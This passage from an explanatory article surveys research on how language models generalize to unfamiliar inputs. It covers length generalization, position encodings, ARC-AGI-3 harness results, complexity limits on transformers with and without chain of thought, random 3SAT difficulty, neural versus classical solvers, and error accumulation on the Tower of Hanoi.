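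The models quickly learned an unseen pair when it made up about 0.015 per cent of the fine-tuning data, or roughly one example in 6,700. Zhao and colleagues regard such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of inputs familiar to the model. Because so little data was needed, their result is harder to apply to web-trained models, for which a few relevant pages among billions might make a task familiar.

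### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that the first version of the study used a model too small, at about 600,000 parameters, to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argued that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because it never requires a choice between approaches. Reasoning models often write "wait" and change direction, but the artificial language gives them no way to do this. Finally, he complained that people also reason badly outside their fields and that the study had no human comparison. This last point is a fair objection to the word "mirage", but it does not make the models more accurate.

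A later version of the study partly addresses the objection about size. It includes the 3-billion-parameter models and two larger ones trained on web data, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. These two gave random answers in the artificial language at first, so Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them on it before testing.

| Test after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, fully correct (%) | Qwen3 14B, fully correct (%) |
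|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair of operations | 100 | 100 |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| At least one new operation | 0 | 0 |
| One step instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 per cent noise in the query | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| 30 per cent noise in the query | 1.09 | 0.22 |

Model size did not prevent the failures. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of one narrow exercise, which may make a model less flexible than it was before. Asking Qwen3 in plain English to shift some letters twice, without any fine-tuning, would probably be more informative about ordinary use. It is also hard to attribute the noise results to format alone, because inserting or deleting a token can also change the length of the string or the number of steps.

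### Why longer inputs cause trouble

Length is the easiest kind of unfamiliarity to measure. Language models have difficulty with unfamiliar lengths partly because of how they represent the order of tokens. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that process each token by taking weighted averages over other tokens, a step called attention. Attention needs extra information to distinguish the fifth token from the fiftieth, and the position encoding supplies it.

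Learned absolute encodings use a separate vector for every position. If the longest training input has 32 tokens, training never sets a vector for position 33, so the encoding is "inherently undefined" there (*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, 2026). Relative encodings instead use the distance between two tokens. The most common one, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the tokens. A rule such as "look one token back" then works the same way at position 30 and at position 3,000. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studied a task that isolates selection by relative position and found that rotary encodings carried the rule over to new lengths exactly, while absolute encodings did not carry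 it beyond the training range.

Even a rule that carries over to longer inputs can lose accuracy, because attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. Suppose the right token scores 5 points higher than every other token. Attention uses the same softmax function as a classifier, so with *n* tokens the right one receives a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + *n* − 1). That is 0.83 for 32 tokens, 0.37 for 256 and 0.015 for 10,000. The right token still has the largest weight, but the other tokens together make up a growing share of the average. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* attributes the loss of accuracy on longer inputs to this dilution.

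*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that a relative encoding can extend a rule exactly to longer inputs only if the distance it has to look back settles on a single value. "Copy the previous token" meets this condition, but "copy the middle token" does not, because the middle moves further away as the input grows. The theory covers only position, in a single attention head. A model can also find a token by its content, such as the last mention of a name, and some tasks extend to longer inputs that way.

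The evidence on which position encoding works best is mixed. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* cites work suggesting that RoPE, as normally implemented, may impair performance on longer inputs, and earlier experiments often favoured no encoding. But *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tested something slightly different, how well models transfer the ability to handle long inputs from one task to a related one, and found RoPE consistently better. Results also depend on luck in training. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment that trains models on inputs of 8 to 32 items, tests them on inputs of up to 256, and scores each design by the best of five random seeds. That score measures what a design can learn, which may be well above what a single training run would achieve.

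Most remedies make long inputs less unfamiliar. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replaced whole-number positions with randomly sampled continuous values during training, so that longer inputs no longer had position values unlike any seen in training. They reported better results on longer inputs. Zhao and colleagues got some improvement by grouping and cutting their training text so that its effective length varied, but padding every example to the same maximum length did not help. *Extrapolation by Association* found that training on a related task with longer inputs can also help. None of these remedies helps if the model has learned a shortcut that works only at the lengths in its training data and nothing in those data contradicts it.

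### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Sun and colleagues built OMEGA to test whether models can extend what they have learned in mathematics. Its 40 problem templates have adjustable difficulty and answers that a program can compute. Exploratory problems are harder versions of a familiar type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one. Compositional problems combine two skills that the model has practised separately. Transformative problems look familiar but require a different strategy.

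One of the transformative problems is to count the words of length *n* that can be made from three letters when there are only *n* − 1 copies of each. In the training problems, the model can go through the cases one by one, but here it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the outputs that earn a reward more likely. Each experiment used 1,000 problems. On logic puzzles with an initial accuracy of 30 per cent, training on the two easiest levels added 61 percentage points at those levels and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. But on a task about greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at its initial 3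 per cent.

Training raised accuracy on one kind of polygon problem by nearly 70 points, from 13 per cent, but problems that required two trained skills together improved by 6 points or less in most settings. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one. Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. On matrix-rank problems, the model solved 70 per cent of the transformative versions before this training, and training on the conventional versions lowered that by 30 points.

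The design gives good evidence about what the added training taught the model, but nobody outside Alibaba knows what the model had seen before that training. The 70 per cent result on matrix rank may mean that the model was already familiar with the "new" strategy. A 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 problems are also a small test of what reinforcement learning can do.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading reasoning models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy was near the maximum on easy problems and fell towards zero on the hardest. Harder problems take more steps, so some of that decline could come from accumulated small errors rather than from unfamiliarity. But in DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at matrix rank, calculation fell from about 65 per cent of the chain of thought at the easiest level to under 40 per cent at level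 7, while guesses took up a larger share. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those at the easier levels, so arithmetic errors do not fully explain the decline.

More recent evidence suggests that language models can sometimes go beyond known solutions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines. Because the problem was unsolved, the training text cannot have contained a solution, though it may have contained every technique the proof needed. One success does not show how often the model fails at such problems.

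### What reinforcement learning carries over

Studies from 2026 found mixed results on whether reinforcement learning in one area helps in others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, on the same mathematics problems. Mathematics scores rose consistently, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Adding programming problems improved programming scores but did not help on every task. The study's other tasks were "out of domain" in the sense that the reinforcement learning did not include them. They were not necessarily OOD for the models, which had already been trained on much of the web, so a falling score may reflect forgetting more than a failure to extend a skill.

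*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied agents, which are models that take a series of actions towards a goal. It trained them on household chores in a text-based simulation and tested them in a simulated online shop. Agents that reasoned step by step during training succeeded on 30.5 per cent of the shopping tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent for agents trained without such reasoning. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the model failed on an unfamiliar task even with a chain of thought. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents started with broad knowledge expressed in ordinary language, which a chain of thought can draw on, and the small models Zhao and colleagues used had none.

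The choice of training problems also matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analysed training that rewards only the final answer. With the right data, this training favoured step-by-step methods that also worked out of distribution, but learning became intractable without simple examples. A developer whose users ask only hard questions may therefore do better to include some easy ones in training, even though this makes the training distribution less like the questions users ask.

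### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player that tries everything scores low. People can solve all of the games, but at release the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

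About six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It played through the Standard harness, software that runs every model under the same conditions and carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. At its highest reasoning setting in the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

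Some of the gain comes from memory. In July, OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by retaining its reasoning and condensing long histories. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness even with its reasoning setting at "none". The very low early scores therefore probably did not measure only how badly models handled unfamiliar games. But Astra, the newer model, did much better than Sol under identical conditions, scoring 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness to Sol's 7.8 per cent.

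Training aimed at the format could explain part of that improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer might do this for the older puzzles. A model generates similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats this until the training data densely cover the space of possible puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not, and cites the colour names in Gemini's reasoning as evidence. A developer could do the same with grid games, but ARC Prize does not report what Astra was trained on.

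The foundation tried to make the games differ from one another. Its designers looked for a single program that could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar. Memorised solutions to the public games are therefore unlikely to get a model far on the private ones. However, the private games could still resemble games that a developer generated in-house, especially since all the foundation's games draw on a short list of ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry.

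Astra's records suggest that it worked out rules as it played. It kept compact notes on objects, controls and plans in its own notation. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with moving guards and checked their predictions against what happened. It may have learned to explore this way from thousands of similar games. Even then, the skill would work on games it has not seen, whereas the small models of Zhao and colleagues did not generalize to a fourth pair of operations. It is less clear how widely the skill applies, because every game on the test has the same kind of grid and controls, fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize says that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. A better test would be to give the same model unfamiliar games in a format that no developer had seen beforehand.

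## Problems whose search grows exponentially

A task can be entirely familiar and still take too much computation. Satisfiability, for example, appears in most algorithms textbooks, and a language model can usually explain how to look for an assignment that meets a list of conditions, but finding one may take far too long. The size of problem a model can handle depends partly on how much computation it can do before it answers, and theorists have found fairly precise limits on that amount.

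### One pass through the network

A transformer sends every token through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input gives it more tokens to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of gates that each read some bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

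Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate text can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their main assumption is that each number inside the network has on the order of log *n* bits of precision for an input of *n* tokens. About 20 bits are enough to identify any position among a million tokens, but far too few to store the whole input in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on less realistic assumptions, such as infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) strengthened the case for the limit by deriving it even for precision far beyond what is practical. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought tend to place them inside TC⁰.

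Real networks may be weaker still, because they use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, and round after every addition. The earlier proofs assume that all the numbers are added exactly and rounded once at the end. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that constant precision with immediate rounding confines a transformer to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. Such a network cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

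Tracking shuffled cups illustrates the effect of having too few serial steps. Someone rearranges five cups *n* times and asks where one of them ended up. A person can follow the cup one move at a time, but a transformer that answers immediately has to combine all *n* rearrangements in a fixed number of layers. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can do this for every *n*.

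### What a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit does not apply to a model that reads its own output. Li and colleagues proved that with *T* steps of chain of thought, a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that circuits with about *T* gates can solve. In their construction, the transformer computes one gate per token.

A small circuit that computes "*x*₂ and not *x*₁" has two gates. One flips *x*₁, and the other computes the AND of the result and *x*₂. If *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, the transformer writes 1 for the flipped bit, reads that 1 back, combines it with *x*₂ and writes 1 as the answer. At each step, the position encoding specifies what kind of gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the inputs, and the next part of the layer computes the gate. Each token the transformer writes re-enters the network at the bottom layer,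 so the depth of the original circuit no longer matters.

In this account, the model benefits from the results it writes down, so extra tokens without content should not help with such problems. That fits an older experiment that Li and colleagues cite, where a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than when it answered directly.

They also trained small transformers on the cup problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five positions. With one, even shallow networks learned the task. The chain of thought could have helped only because it contained more training labels, so the researchers also trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These networks did much worse, which supports the serial-step explanation.

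The problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on the number of steps in its chain of thought. If a chain has only about log *n* steps, the number of possible chains is polynomial in *n*, and a constant-depth circuit can examine all of them in parallel. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that such short chains leave a transformer inside AC⁰ or TC⁰. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) starts from that paper's more detailed bounds, which show that a chain of *r* steps can do at least what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does in about *r* steps, and at most what one does in about *r*² + *n*² steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

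### Polynomial chains and NP-complete problems

These results imply that a transformer could solve every instance of an NP-complete problem with a polynomial number of tokens only if P equals NP. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, so in their setting, success on every instance would mean that all NP problems have circuits of polynomial size, which complexity theorists also doubt. The faster 3SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not change either conclusion, because their running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

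A model could in principle solve these problems by writing out and testing every assignment in a chain of thought of exponential length. Suppose it performs a trillion arithmetic operations per token and writes 100,000 tokens, for a total of 10¹⁷ operations. Even if each operation tested a complete assignment, which is very optimistic, the model could exhaust the assignments of only 56 variables. Doubling the length of the chain would add one variable. A cleverer search could handle more variables.

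These results don't show how often a model will be right on the problems people give it. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve hard problems easily when *n* is small. Ten variables have 1,024 assignments, for example, and a constant-depth circuit with a separate branch for each can check them all in parallel. The results are also conditional, because satisfiability lies outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ differs from NP, which almost everyone believes but no one has proved.

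The limits are also worst-case results, so the instances a model fails on may be rare. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, so a model may fail on a problem that its architecture could handle.

### Where random formulas become hard

Measuring accuracy on typical instances requires a supply of new problems of adjustable difficulty, which random 3SAT provides. The experimenter fixes *n* variables and generates *m* conditions, called clauses. For each clause, the experimenter picks three variables at random and negates some of them at random. The clause requires at least one of the three resulting statements to be true. The ratio α = *m*/*n* largely determines how hard the formula is.

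A clause rules out one in eight assignments, because only one of the eight ways to set its three variables makes all three statements false. The expected number of satisfying assignments for a random formula with n variables and m clauses is therefore 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. For ten variables, that is about 71 out of 1,024 with 20 clauses, 3.3 with 43 clauses and 0.02 with 80 clauses. The expected number falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. Most large formulas become unsatisfiable earlier, at about 4.267 clauses per variable, but the average stays above 1 until 5.19 because a few unusual formulas have very many solutions.

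As formulas get larger, the change at 4.267 gets sharper, and physicists and computer scientists call it a phase transition. Search also takes longest there. A standard solver sets one variable, works out which other values that forces, and goes back to an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction. Far below the threshold, formulas have so many solutions that the solver seldom has to go back. Far above it, contradictions appear after a few choices and cut off most of the search. Near the threshold, a wrong choice may not lead to a contradiction until many more variables have values, so the solver discards a lot of work.

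*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato et al., 2025) tested five language models on about 5,000 such formulas, with up to 10 variables and 110 clauses. It presented most of the formulas as a menu puzzle in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a guest. A guest who likes soup and rice but dislikes fish is satisfied if the order includes soup or rice, or leaves out fish. The model had to find an order that satisfied every guest or report that none existed.

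GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well when the ratio was far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent in the hard region. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no difference there. DeepSeek R1, the one reasoning model in the main comparison, also did worse near the threshold, but it was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were on easy formulas.

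Far from the threshold, a model can be accurate without much searching. With 80 clauses and ten variables, at least 97 per cent of random formulas have no solution, so a model can score well by answering that a long list of demands is impossible. With very few clauses, a simple rule such as ordering whatever most guests like often works. Hazra and colleagues found that the four ordinary models did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, as one would expect if they were mostly making plausible guesses. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share.

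Results on easier kinds of satisfiability support the same conclusion. In 2SAT, each clause has only two variables, and a polynomial-time method exists because setting one variable wrongly forces a chain of other values that exposes the mistake. The ordinary models' accuracy still dipped at the ratio where random 2SAT formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, so the dip cannot be due to NP-completeness alone. It occurs wherever a formula's general appearance no longer indicates the answer. R1 was nearly perfect on 2SAT and on Horn satisfiability, another polynomial-time version.

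### How R1 searched, and why it failed

Hazra and colleagues also read R1's chains of thought and found recognisable search techniques, such as choosing the variable that occurs most often, working out forced values and returning to an earlier decision after a contradiction. GPT-4o instead made one choice after another without going back. R1's output also grew with the length of the problem, while the other models' output stayed about the same length.

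Most of R1's errors were mistakes in carrying out the search. In one case it missed one of the 48 clauses. In another it went back to an earlier choice but still treated a later variable as assigned. It also often declared a formula unsatisfiable without exploring every branch. Its search was less orderly on the menu puzzles than on the same kind of problem written as lists of numbers.

With ten variables, the search is still small. There are 1,024 assignments, which an ordinary computer can test in a fraction of a second, and a model that needed 50 tokens for each could list them all in about 51,000 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that models make mistakes or give up even when an exhaustive search would still fit into a long chain of thought. At 20 variables there are over a million assignments, so an exhaustive search no longer fits, and success depends on how well the model prunes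 the search. Conventional solvers handle thousands of variables, and Hazra and colleagues recommend combining language models with them.

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles of adjustable size. These included satisfiability, graph colouring and Sudoku, as well as the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is long but needs no search. The paper reports that accuracy was high on small versions but fell rapidly, often by more than 50 per cent, beyond a size that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

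In search problems, an abrupt collapse in accuracy is only weak evidence of superficial pattern matching. The researchers had proposed beforehand that such a collapse would point to pattern matching, and that a model that really executes an algorithm should get worse gradually. But a flawless searcher that tests assignments one by one, up to a limit of a million, would settle every formula with 19 variables and get through only 3 per cent of the assignments for a formula with 25. Its accuracy on formulas with few or no solutions would collapse between 19 and 25 variables, even though it followed its algorithm perfectly. Telling this apart from pattern matching requires looking at the intermediate steps, as Hazra and colleagues did.

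### Neural networks against classical search

Specialised systems can handle larger formulas. Graph neural networks are a natural choice because a formula is easy to represent as a graph that links each variable to the clauses containing it. The network repeatedly passes information back and forth along these links, then outputs a value for each variable. Many papers have claimed that such networks beat classical methods on hard constraint problems, but the test sets were often small or easy.

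*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) compares three such networks with classical algorithms on random satisfiability and graph colouring. Graph colouring means giving each point of a graph one of *q* colours so that linked points always differ. It also has a threshold, which depends on the average number of links per point. The comparison includes 4SAT, which has four variables in each clause, and colouring with five colours, because classical methods can typically get quite close to the threshold in 3SAT but not in 4SAT.

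Among the classical methods, Focused Metropolis Search (FMS) did best. It starts from an arbitrary assignment, picks a violated clause at random, and considers flipping one of its variables. It always accepts a flip that does not increase the number of violated clauses, and accepts a flip that adds *k* violations with probability η*ᵏ*. With η = 0.37 for 3SAT, it accepts a flip that adds two violations about 14 per cent of the time. Accepting some harmful flips helps it escape from assignments that no single flip can improve. Simulated annealing works similarly, but chooses variables from the whole formula and accepts fewer harmful flips over time.

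| Method | 3SAT (%) | 4SAT (%) | 3 colours (%) | 5 colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT (network) | 84.48 | 47.52 | – | – |
| QuerySAT (network) | 92.38 | 66.57 | 63.15 | 39.33 |
| rPI-GNN (network) | – | – | 92.49 | 68.68 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75 | 82.61 | 90.25 | 74.54 |
| FMS | 99.98 | 95.15 | 99.96 | 80.73 |

Each score is the share of solvable instances, with up to 256 variables or points, that a method solved. The networks came fairly close on 3SAT and on colouring with three colours, where rPI-GNN beat simulated annealing, but fell well behind on the harder problems. The measure favours FMS somewhat, because Skenderi and colleagues counted an instance as solvable only if one of their algorithms had found a solution, and extra-long runs of FMS found most of those solutions.

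Estimating how close each method gets to the threshold as formulas grow very large, which the researchers also did, avoids this problem. In 4SAT, where solutions typically exist up to a ratio of 9.931, FMS finds them up to about 9.8, QuerySAT up to about 9.1 and NeuroSAT up to 8.1 at most. The gap is smaller in 3SAT, where FMS reaches 4.2, QuerySAT 4.1 and NeuroSAT 3.8.

The networks scored lower and were also slower. On 3SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and 4.1 clauses per variable, FMS took 1.83 seconds on average, NeuroSAT 14.57 and QuerySAT 134.43, not counting training time. The networks had trained on formulas with at most 256 variables, and their performance deteriorated at 1,024. NeuroSAT did much worse with a fixed 32 rounds of message passing than when the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of variables. A fixed number of rounds limits a graph network much as a fixed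 number of layers limits a transformer.

The FMS result illustrates that a worst-case bound can be a poor guide to the difficulty of typical instances. A formula with 1,024 variables has about 10³⁰⁸ assignments, yet FMS usually finds a satisfying one in seconds when the ratio is a little below the threshold. It does not do so when the ratio is very close to the threshold, and it can never prove that a formula has no solution, because it does not keep track of what it has ruled out.

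The three networks represent well-known designs, but the comparison does not include networks that guide a classical solver's choices instead of replacing the solver.

### Problems that differ in one detail

Language models can avoid doing a search in their own text by writing a program that does it. The model then has to recognise what kind of problem it has, choose a suitable algorithm and write correct code. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, built a benchmark that tests this by pairing each NP-complete problem with a close relative that can be solved in polynomial time.

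Graph colouring with two and three colours is one of the twelve pairs. With two colours, colouring one point red forces all its neighbours to be blue, their neighbours to be red, and so on. A program therefore either finishes the colouring or quickly runs into a conflict. With three colours, each neighbour of a red point can still be blue or green, and the program may have to try many combinations. Other pairs contrast 3SAT with 2SAT, and general job-shop scheduling with a production line of only two machines.

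The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite each problem as a practical scenario, without the usual textbook wording, until a panel of four other models failed or ten rounds had passed. Automatic checks were meant to keep the answers and the complexity class the same. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 480 rewritten statements and found that 4.2 per cent were unfaithful to the original. The researchers removed those, but a similar share of the statements outside the sample may be flawed. The final set has 2,114 statements.

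Each of twelve models wrote one Python program per statement, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test case. Averaged over models and problem families, 35.4 per cent of programs were correct for the NP-complete problems and 63.8 per cent for their polynomial twins. Every model did worse on the NP-complete problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, scored 68.4 per cent on them and 94.4 per cent on the twins. The open model Qwen3.8-27B had the largest difference, scoring 21.2 and 75.5 per cent.

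Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that most failures come from incorrect or broken programs, not from time limits. When they raised the limit from one second to ten, average accuracy on NP-complete problems rose only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent, and no model gained more than 5.1 points. (Both figures are below the 35.4 per cent average, probably because that average gives equal weight to every problem family.)

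The small gain is not strong evidence for this by itself. A program that tries all 2ⁿ possibilities can handle only about three more variables when given ten times as much time, so one that is far too slow to finish in one second usually won't finish in ten. The breakdown of failures is more informative. Across all models, 60.9 per cent of test cases failed for NP-complete problems and 37.6 per cent for their twins. Multiplying these rates by the reported share of each type of failure gives the following percentages of all test cases.

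| Result of a test case | NP-complete (%) | Polynomial twin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 39.1 | 62.4 |
| Program crashed | 26.9 | 8.7 |
| Wrong answer | 20.2 | 17.5 |
| Ran out of time | 13.8 | 11.4 |

Crashes account for about 18 points of the 23-point gap between the two failure rates, and timeouts for fewer than three. Nearly half the crashes came from malformed code, such as a program that breaks off in the middle or contains ordinary prose. Another 27 per cent came from misreading the input format. Search that took too long was a major problem only in some problem families, notably exact cover and linear arrangement, where it caused about 46 per cent of the failures on NP-complete cases.

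So the difference between 35.4 and 63.8 per cent mostly does not come from running out of computation. Reference programs exist for all the problems, and the test cases are small enough for those programs to solve. A likely reason for the extra crashes is that an exact method for an NP-complete problem tends to need longer and more intricate code than its polynomial counterpart. If some programs broke off because the model reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens, the model ran out of computation while writing the program, not while searching. The totals also pool all twelve models, and the weaker ones contribute most of the failures, so the totals may not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 26 points.

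Results on edge colouring support the explanation based on intricate code. The task is to colour the links of a graph so that links that meet at a point have different colours. The polynomial version has a fast algorithm that is hard to implement correctly, and models scored 26.7 per cent on it, only slightly more than the 24.2 per cent on the NP-complete version. The gap was also small in 3-D matching, where the task is to find compatible groups of three, at 64.4 against 69.6 per cent. Complexity class is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a problem is for a model that writes code.

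The wording mattered about as much as the complexity class. On the original statements, models averaged 61.4 per cent for NP-complete problems and 86.0 per cent for their polynomial twins. On the final rewritten versions, the averages were 41.9 and 56.4 per cent. Removing the textbook wording lowered the average on the polynomial problems by 29.6 points, more than the original gap of 24.6 points between the classes. The rewriting process selected for versions that language models fail on, so ordinary rephrasing would probably lower scores less. Even so, a model that solves a standard 2SAT exercise may fail to recognise the same structure in a scheduling request, and a shortage of computing power would not explain that failure.

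### Falling accuracy without any search

Accuracy can decline as problems grow even when they require no search, so a decline alone does not show computational explosion. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tests five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of smaller models trained on the outputs of R1, on four simple tasks. These are adding up *n* numbers, checking whether *n* brackets are properly nested, deciding whether a string of *n* bits contains an odd number of ones, and returning the item at a given position in a list of *n*. Each has an obvious method that takes at most about *n* steps. The tests used 100 instances of each size from 2 to 500.

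Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with size anyway. The researchers fitted the curve

*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) e^(−*n*/ν)

in which *p*₀ is the accuracy on the smallest possible instance, *p*∞ is the level that remains on very large ones, and ν is the scale of the decline. A yes-or-no task leaves a larger model with about 50 per cent from guessing. In addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and about 364 for the largest, with 70 billion. If *p*₀ were 1 and *p*∞ were 0, the smallest model would add up 100 numbers correctly about 2 per cent of the time and the largest about 76 per cent of the time. By 500 numbers, the largest would be down to 25 per cent.

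Larger models were better, but with diminishing returns. For addition, ν was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69 (95 per cent credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. The exponent was also between 0 and 1 in the other tasks.

The length of the correct answers, including the chain of thought, grew as a power of *n*. For finding an item in a list, the exponent was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the length of the list made the output less than 1.5 times as long. Larger models did not consistently use fewer tokens. These lengths cover only the instances that a model solved, which may have been the ones it could solve with short outputs. The researchers also stopped any output that reached 75,000 tokens and counted it as wrong, so some of the smaller models' failures came from not reaching an answer within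 that limit.

The study covers one family of models built from different base models, which might explain some of the differences between sizes. It is still a useful control for the experiments on satisfiability. A small, constant chance of error at each step is enough to make accuracy fall exponentially, even when the work grows only in proportion to *n*. An accuracy curve alone therefore cannot show whether a search became too large or a model made an error during a long calculation.

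## Long solutions and the build-up of small errors

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a very long solution but requires no search, so it can show how well a model carries out a long calculation. It has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other *n* − 1 disks have to move to the middle peg before the largest disk can move, and then back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves in total. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

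A simple rule determines every move. On every other move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed direction, which depends on whether *n* is odd or even. On the moves in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. The number of moves grows exponentially with *n*, but each one is easy to work out, whereas the route planner's answer is a short list of stops that is hard to find.

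### What independent errors predict

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all *T* steps right is *p*ᵀ. Over 10,000 steps, a model with 99.99 per cent accuracy per step succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy succeeds about 0.005 per cent of the time. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*). Raising the accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases that number from 69 to 693.

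A steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse when puzzle size is measured in disks. A model with an accuracy of 99.5 per cent per move would solve 86 per cent of five-disk puzzles, 53 per cent of seven-disk puzzles, 8 per cent of nine-disk puzzles and fewer than 1 per cent of ten-disk puzzles. The success rate falls between seven disks and ten because the solution becomes eight times as long, while the model stays the same.

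This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that one error does not make another more likely, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Each assumption is wrong in some experiments.

### The Apple study and its critics

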